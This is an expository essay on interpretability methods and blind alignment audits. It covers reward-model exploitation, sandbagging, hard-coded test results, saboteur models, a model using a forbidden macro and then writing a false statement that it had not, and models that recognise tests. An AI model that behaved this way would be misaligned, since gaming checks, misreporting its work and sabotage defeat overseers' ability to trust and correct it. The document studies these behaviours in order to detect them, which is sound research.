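Patching can show that part of a model matters without showing what it contributes. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace the intermediate steps between a prompt and an answer.

The researchers first train a replacement for the model's MLP layers, the parts that process each token separately. Like a sparse autoencoder, the replacement has a large dictionary of latents, only a few of which are active at a time. But it predicts the MLP layers' output instead of rebuilding their input, and each latent can contribute to several later layers. An 18-layer language model with the replacement chose the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident.

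A replacement that agrees with the original model only half the time can't explain a particular answer, so for each prompt the researchers add the replacement's errors back in as fixed terms. They also freeze the attention weights at the original model's values. The result matches the original's output exactly by construction, so the match is no evidence that the two work the same way.

The graph's arrows show how much each latent contributes to the next. If a latent has a strength of 2 and its connection to another has a weight of 1.5, it contributes 3. This is gradient times input again, but freezing the non-linear steps makes the contributions add up exactly in the replacement model, as they do in a linear model. They are only approximate for the original model.

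*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph had a path from latents for Dallas to latents for Texas, which together with latents for "capital" promoted "Austin". It also had a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

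The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but left those for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This swap probably would not have worked if the model had only memorized that Dallas goes with Austin.

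But some checks of this kind are less demanding than they look. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that the direct effects on earlier latents will agree with the graph, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also grouped the latents by hand, though before measuring the effects.

Ameisen and colleagues' broader tests on the 18-layer model gave mixed results. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first latent. When they made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so long chains of arrows in the graph are less trustworthy than short ones.

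Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Freezing attention causes one kind of failure. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to choose the year the Second World War ended and answered "B", the letter next to 1945. The graph showed that the model gave this answer because latents marked B as correct, but not how the model had identified B as correct. For a disguised request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

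Lindsey and colleagues say that failing to find a problem in a safety audit would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe. Other groups can now test the method, since Anthropic released software for models with public weights in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

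### Patching through a dormant pathway

When researchers patch a single direction in the activations instead of a whole layer, the intervention can have the expected effect even though they have identified the wrong part of the model. They often find the direction with distributed alignment search, which uses training to adjust a direction until patching along it changes the model's answers as intended. Makelov and colleagues showed that this search can find a direction that the model doesn't normally use.

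Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$. It computes three numbers, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, the second can affect the output but is always zero, and only the third carries the signal. Suppose the input is 1, and we patch in activations from a run where it was 5. Patching the third number gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and the correct output, 5. Patching along the diagonal between the first two numbers adds 2 to each of them, which gives $(3, 2, 1)$ and an output of $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The output is the same, but this patch produces it by making the second number nonzero, which no real input does.

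Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. They patched between sentences with the two names in opposite orders, so a successful patch makes the model prefer the wrong name. In the table, a reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average. The running total is the list of numbers that every layer adds its output to.

| What the researchers patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
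|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| A trained direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A trained direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part is the part of a direction that the layer's output weights cancel out. Taking it out removed most of the effect in the MLP layer but little of the effect in the running total. The first row is another warning sign, because patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer, while patching one direction within it nearly halved the preference.

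Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the test can reject a good direction. In the copying network, they removed the disconnected part of the direction for the third number, and the output after patching fell from 5 to 1.8. Their calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter. Restoring it to full length brings the output back to 5, but the same is true of the dormant direction, so the corrected test can't tell the two apart in this network. Without the correction, the good direction does worse than the dormant one (1.8 against 2.6). Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test is unreliable here, although their example depends on leaving the direction shortened.

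Wu and colleagues also count a patch that changes only about 4% of answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a model often share a signal, so three patches of this strength could together change the answer. Wu and colleagues point out that a 50% reduction can be trivial, as when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. In GPT-2, however, the model initially favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and a 46.7% reduction in the logit difference brings this down to roughly 6 to 1.

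Wu and colleagues would call these results discoveries about how a network distributes information, not illusions. The distinction may not matter for controlling a model, but explaining why it gave an answer requires evidence that the pathway is active without patching. Makelov and colleagues also showed that editing a model's weights can change a factual answer through a dormant pathway, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model had stored the fact.

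### Redundant parts and rival explanations

Interventions can also make important parts look irrelevant. Suppose two parts of a model each carry a signal of 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, and the model's preference for the right answer is 4 times the larger signal. Removing either part alone leaves the preference at 4, so neither seems to matter. Removing both lowers it to 0. Patching either one into the altered run restores 100% of the preference, so each seems to explain all of it. Researchers who ran only one of these experiments would miss that the two parts are redundant.

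Real models have this kind of redundancy, including backup parts that become active only when another part is removed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* identifies such overlapping causes as a general problem for causal methods. Testing combinations of parts helps, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 144 attention heads has 10,296 pairs of heads and almost half a million sets of three.

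Even exhaustive testing may not yield a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many circuits within it reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

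Méloux and colleagues also started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. One way to compute "exclusive or" is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another, which has different intermediate steps, is to check for each of the two combinations in which exactly one input is true. To test whether a network uses a particular step, researchers swap the matching activations between two inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms that Méloux and colleagues tested scored 100%, each in several places in the network.

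This undermines the claim that a circuit with a perfect score is *the* algorithm the model uses. Circuits can still be useful, because if two of them predict the effects of the same interventions, either may be good enough for controlling the model. It is uncertain how far results from such tiny networks apply to language models, where nobody can check every circuit.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. To look for an algorithm's steps in a network, researchers apply a function, called an alignment map, to the activations, swap part of the result between two inputs, and then reverse the function. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can match any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that different inputs produce different activations.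 A powerful enough map can then identify the input from its activations and work out the algorithm's steps itself, much as a powerful probe can memorize its labels.

They confirmed this on the task with Mary and John. Using complicated maps, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on language models with random weights. They also found near-perfect matches in the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. This is the closest equivalent to the heat maps that survived randomization, even though this method intervenes on the model. Swapping activations therefore doesn't prevent misleading results if the researchers' own map performs the computation.

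### Stricter tests for circuits

The simplest remedy is to limit how complex the map can be. Sutter and colleagues note that the problem doesn't arise with linear maps, which most studies use. However, a linear map misses any information that a model stores non-linearly, and there is no agreed rule for how much complexity to allow. Sutter and colleagues also found that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as a language model's training progressed. It therefore seems better to report accuracy at several levels of map complexity, for both trained and random networks, than only the best score. If a trained network matches an algorithm with a much simpler map than a random network needs, that is reasonable evidence that training mattered.

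In 2024, Claudia Shi and colleagues developed statistical tests to check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour depends on the circuit more than on other parts, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. Of six circuits from earlier research, those that researchers had built into a model by hand met these criteria well, while those discovered in trained language models met them to varying degrees. Comparing a circuit with alternatives in this way is more informative than reporting that it reproduces 90% of a model's performance, since many other circuits might do the same.

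The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods on four tasks and five models. One part tests how well methods find circuits, and the other tests how well they find particular variables in the activations. For circuits, attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to remove did best, so gradient estimates can be useful despite their errors. For variables, distributed alignment search did best, while SAE latents were no better than ordinary neurons. Makelov and colleagues' objection still applies despite this result, because a direction can control the output without being the one the model normally uses.

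### An attention head that responds to X-ray labels

Researchers can apply the same methods to medical images. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for attention heads that respond to the text hospitals stamp on chest X-rays. They examined all 144 heads of a vision transformer, which divides an image into 196 patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens.

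On an X-ray with text in the top left corner, one head in layer 8 put 34.6% of its attention on a single patch there, compared with about 0.5% if its attention were spread evenly. The researchers called the head's behaviour spurious if its average attention to the top left corner was more than twice that to the centre of the image. It met this threshold on 123 of 200 X-rays from a COVID-19 collection (62%) and on 79% of 200 X-rays from the NIH. Two other vision transformers had similar heads, with rates of 80% and 88%.

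Muhumuza and Kalenzi altered the corner to test what drew the head's attention there. When they covered it with flat grey, the head attended to the corner even more, probably because the grey square stood out. When they instead filled it with texture that resembled the surrounding tissue, attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the images with spurious behaviour and stayed about the same (0.99) in the others. This is good evidence that something in the corner draws the head's attention. It may be contrast rather than text, since removing the text also removes contrast, and the grey square drew attention too.

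The researchers next switched off the head in a classifier trained to make diagnoses from chest X-rays. They expected the diagnosis to change more often for images where the head had attended to the corner.

| Heads switched off | Diagnoses changed, images with spurious behaviour | Diagnoses changed, other images | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head in layer 8 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
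| That head and two others | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

Neither difference was significant, and a second classifier gave the same result. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the classifier carries the information about labels in many redundant parts, so removing a few has no specific effect. They argue that tests of a model's output cannot detect shortcuts of this kind.

Redundancy is one possible explanation, but a simpler one is that the classifiers don't rely on the labels. The researchers found the head in a model trained on ordinary photographs, so it couldn't have learned that a label predicts a disease. They then switched the head off in separate classifiers that other people had trained on X-rays. When they trained the original model further on 200 X-rays, the head behaved the same way in almost all the affected images, but a head can attend to a label without the model using that label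 for a diagnosis. The two additional heads are also weak evidence for redundancy. The researchers chose them because their attention was concentrated, yet neither put more than about 9% of it on any one patch, and the paper doesn't show that they respond to labels.

A better test would measure whether the classifiers' diagnoses change on the images with the filled-in corners. The researchers already had these images, but they measured the effect on the head's attention and not on the diagnoses. If the diagnoses changed when the labels disappeared but not when the heads were switched off, redundancy would be a good explanation. If they changed in neither case, the classifiers would probably not be using the labels.

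## Auditing models with deliberately planted flaws

Nobody knows what the X-ray classifiers learned in training, so it is hard to tell whether they relied on hospital labels. Blind audits avoid this problem because researchers plant a flaw in the model and give it to investigators without telling them what the flaw is. Most studies of probes and interventions start from a concept the researchers have already chosen. A company about to release a model has no such starting point, so a blind audit is a more realistic test.

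### One hidden objective, audited repeatedly

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential blind audit of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's hidden objective was to exploit errors in reward models, which companies use in training to score a language model's answers as a human rater would. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), the model had learned of 52 supposed biases in reward models from documents about a fictional Oxford study, and had learned to act on 47 of them. Some were harmless, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but others could hurt someone, such as not recommending a visit to the doctor.

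*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human investigators found the objective. With so few teams, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. It also describes a second audit with human teams, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Jordan Taylor and colleagues, 2025), in which the models deliberately did badly on tests. Investigators who could see only inputs and outputs could not identify the models.

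People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so later researchers gave the same model to AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. At 13% per run, four runs would include at least one success about 43% of the time, so combining the findings probably lost some correct answers.

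Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents in the 2025 study could succeed with an SAE trained on the same text as the target model, but failed with one whose training text left out the fictional documents. The first SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data.

An ordinary text search is therefore an important baseline, and it did very well in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own audit of the model. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training often tried "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they assumed the fault came from the later stages and mostly looked there.

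Outside investigators usually can't search a company's training data, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested agents without it. Some of these agents had a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text and back again. In a typical successful run, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, read the text for the target's activations, and found the behaviour described there as a known bias of reward models. According to AI Beat (2026), agents with this tool found the objective 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for other interpretability methods. SAEs didn't help. They had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them.

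This is an advantage, since neither the natural language autoencoder nor the SAE had the fictional documents in its training text. But the researchers trained both tools at a layer where an earlier study of the same model had found a latent for reward-model bias. When they used a later layer, the text often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's activations, which seems fair but favours the tool that produces such evidence. Even with the tool, more than eight in ten runs failed.

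### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Testing tools on a single planted objective can't show which ones work in general. AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours. The behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents that describe it and half from example conversations. The models also differ in how hard it is to get them to admit their behaviour.

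The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind today's best. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It ended each run by submitting ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each combination of model and tool 16 times, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

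| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the target's answers begin, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations run by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

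In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of replying in a chat. The helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time, runs them and returns the results. None of the three best tools requires access to the target's activations.

Using chat alone, agents reliably found behaviours that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery. The five interpretability tools were two kinds of steering, SAEs, activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into predicted words. These tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the easier models that had learned from documents, but made almost no difference on the easier models that had learned from conversations. On the models that resisted confessing more firmly, agents did three or four percentage points worse with the tools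 than without them.

Interpretability tools did not beat prompting here, but the comparison partly reflects how much work went into each tool. The SAE, activation-oracle and logit-lens tools returned readings from 50 fixed prompts, while the helper could write new prompts to follow up the agent's latest idea. The same prompting tools were no better than chat when the agent used them without a helper. The SAEs were also trained on the ordinary Llama model, so their dictionaries may lack latents for some of the planted behaviours.

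The best tool, text completion with a helper, succeeded in 58.0% of runs on average, but its success varied greatly with how the models were trained. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents, which implies a rate of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. It probably helps that text completion resembles how the document-trained models learned their behaviour. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and resisted confessing most firmly, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Testing on only one kind of planted flaw could therefore give a very misleading ranking of tools.

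### Evidence that investigators miss

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked each tool's output for evidence of the planted behaviour without using an agent. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available without a helper, the agent never tried it. In other runs the tool distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the target roughly a third as many questions as agents with no extra tool, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering models towards honesty often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, and agents wasted time investigating them.

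Agents could also have the right evidence and misinterpret it. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE surfaced latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are closely related to this behavior, but agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents still mistook it for sycophancy. Clinicians had similar difficulty when a heat map highlighted low bone density and they had to work out that the classifier was using the patient's age.

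The agent did better when the evidence suggested an obvious next question. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. On the easier version trained on documents, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose latents for AI governance and regulation led it to ask about policy. The SAE helped but wasn't necessary, since the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with each of two prompting tools.

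### Audits of models without a planted flaw

Adebayo and colleagues found in 2022 that heat maps could highlight a hospital tag even when the classifier ignored it. AuditBench can't measure false alarms of this kind because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour, and its scoring doesn't penalise the nine or ten wrong guesses the agent makes in each run. An agent that included "flatters the user" in every list would automatically succeed on all four flattery models. To get a baseline, researchers could run the same agent on the original Llama and count how often its guesses match one of the 14 planted behaviours.

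Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did include controls. They gave one human auditor five models, three that would sabotage Anthropic's work and two that would not. After Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations, the auditor had two hours to judge the models. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the other two.

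That is a good result, since random guessing would sort all five models correctly only once in 32 tries. But a probability just under 50% doesn't clear a model of suspicion. The control models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, and one gave a clearly false report when acting as a monitor. The saboteurs also made no attempt to hide what they were doing. The audit relied on the models' behaviour and written reasoning, so it isn't evidence for tools that read activations.

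Petri's overall reports and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had usually flagged the incriminating conversations correctly, but averaging obscured their high scores. If 10 of 2,100 conversations contain blatant sabotage and score 10, while the rest score 2, the average is only 2.04. The auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

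### Interpretability in audits before release

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model's release, Anthropic describes trying activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE latents in its alignment assessment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several investigations that used natural language autoencoders. Nobody had planted the flaws being investigated, so the researchers had to confirm their findings in other ways.

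The most convincing case involved early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one example, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The readouts referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and when the researchers changed the word to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They found the same pattern in four other languages and suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. They then found such examples in the training data. The readouts had suggested a cause that anyone with access to the data could check, though retraining without those examples would be an even stronger test.

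In another case, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a software tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The readouts suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this explanation, because latents for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model processed the question. References to deception also appeared in the readouts, but only as the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive, though the graph can't confirm this.

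During its audit, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then added a line to its script stating that it had used none. The readouts described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work. The false statement was already visible in the script, so the readouts added only a possible motive. In a related test, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions rewarded even ones. They edited the readout to describe a penalty for even numbers and converted that edit into a change in the model's activations. This produced more odd answers than a random change did, which shows that the readout captured something that affected the answer. But the result was sensitive to small details, did not replicate through Anthropic's public interface, and came from a different model than the one audited.

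These checks are necessary because the readouts often contain false statements. One readout for a text about Korean history named a historical source the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that true claims were more likely to recur across neighbouring tokens. But they could test these patterns only for claims about the text, not for claims about the model's motives.

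### Detecting whether a model suspects a test

A model that recognizes an audit may behave better than it would in normal use. To check whether Opus 4.6 recognized tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took readouts at 50 random tokens in each conversation and flagged the conversation if any readout indicated that the model thought it was being tested. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), and both were about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 tests, including seven where the model never mentioned a test in its output.

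The 4% is a useful measure of false alarms, but with only 50 sessions the true rate could be as high as 14%. Small errors also add up when each conversation has 50 readouts. If one readout in 1,000 is wrongly flagged, about 5% of conversations will contain a false alarm. Better evidence comes from changing how test-like the situation seems. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test moved the rate in the expected direction on all six tests tried. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic did not raise the rate on any of 11 tests, although several of the reductions were small enough to be noise.

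The method can also miss test awareness that the model states outright. In a scenario testing whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the readouts showed suspicion. The 50 randomly chosen tokens often missed the relevant passage, but even readouts right next to it showed no suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare tests or conditions.

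Anthropic used such a review again for Claude Mythos 5.2, whose system card was published in November. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the audit conversations, and a judge scored whether suspicion of a test had shaped one of the model's choices. The judge gave 43% of the conversations a score of 6 or more out of 10, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no information on how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. If the model behaved better because it suspected a test, the audit is too reassuring. Anthropic could measure this effect by steering the model to suppress the suspicion and repeating the same scenarios. It already used this kind of steering in the audit of Opus 4.6.

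### Planted flaws and natural ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find because a short round of extra training leaves a concentrated trace. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, which tests its methods on AuditBench, subtracts the original model's weights from the altered model's and keeps only the strongest direction in the difference, which isolates the planted behaviour. A flaw that develops gradually, alongside everything else a model learns, may leave no such direction, and there may be no earlier version without the flaw to subtract.

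Investigators do find natural flaws, however, as the replies in Russian show. Sheshadri and colleagues found one in their own benchmark. They had an AI model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviours they hadn't planted, and about a fifth contained messages that the target had written on the user's behalf. The cause was a mistake in the training data for some of the models. After they corrected it and retrained those models, the rate in the worst-affected one fell from 66.3% of responses to 0.6% on a targeted test. They found this flaw by reading what the models wrote, without looking at activations.

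Such discoveries don't reveal how many natural flaws investigators miss. In AuditBench, the researchers know which flaws were planted, so they could count how often an agent with only a chat window failed to find them, which was in 64.5% of its runs. For Opus 4.6, there is no list of flaws to check against.
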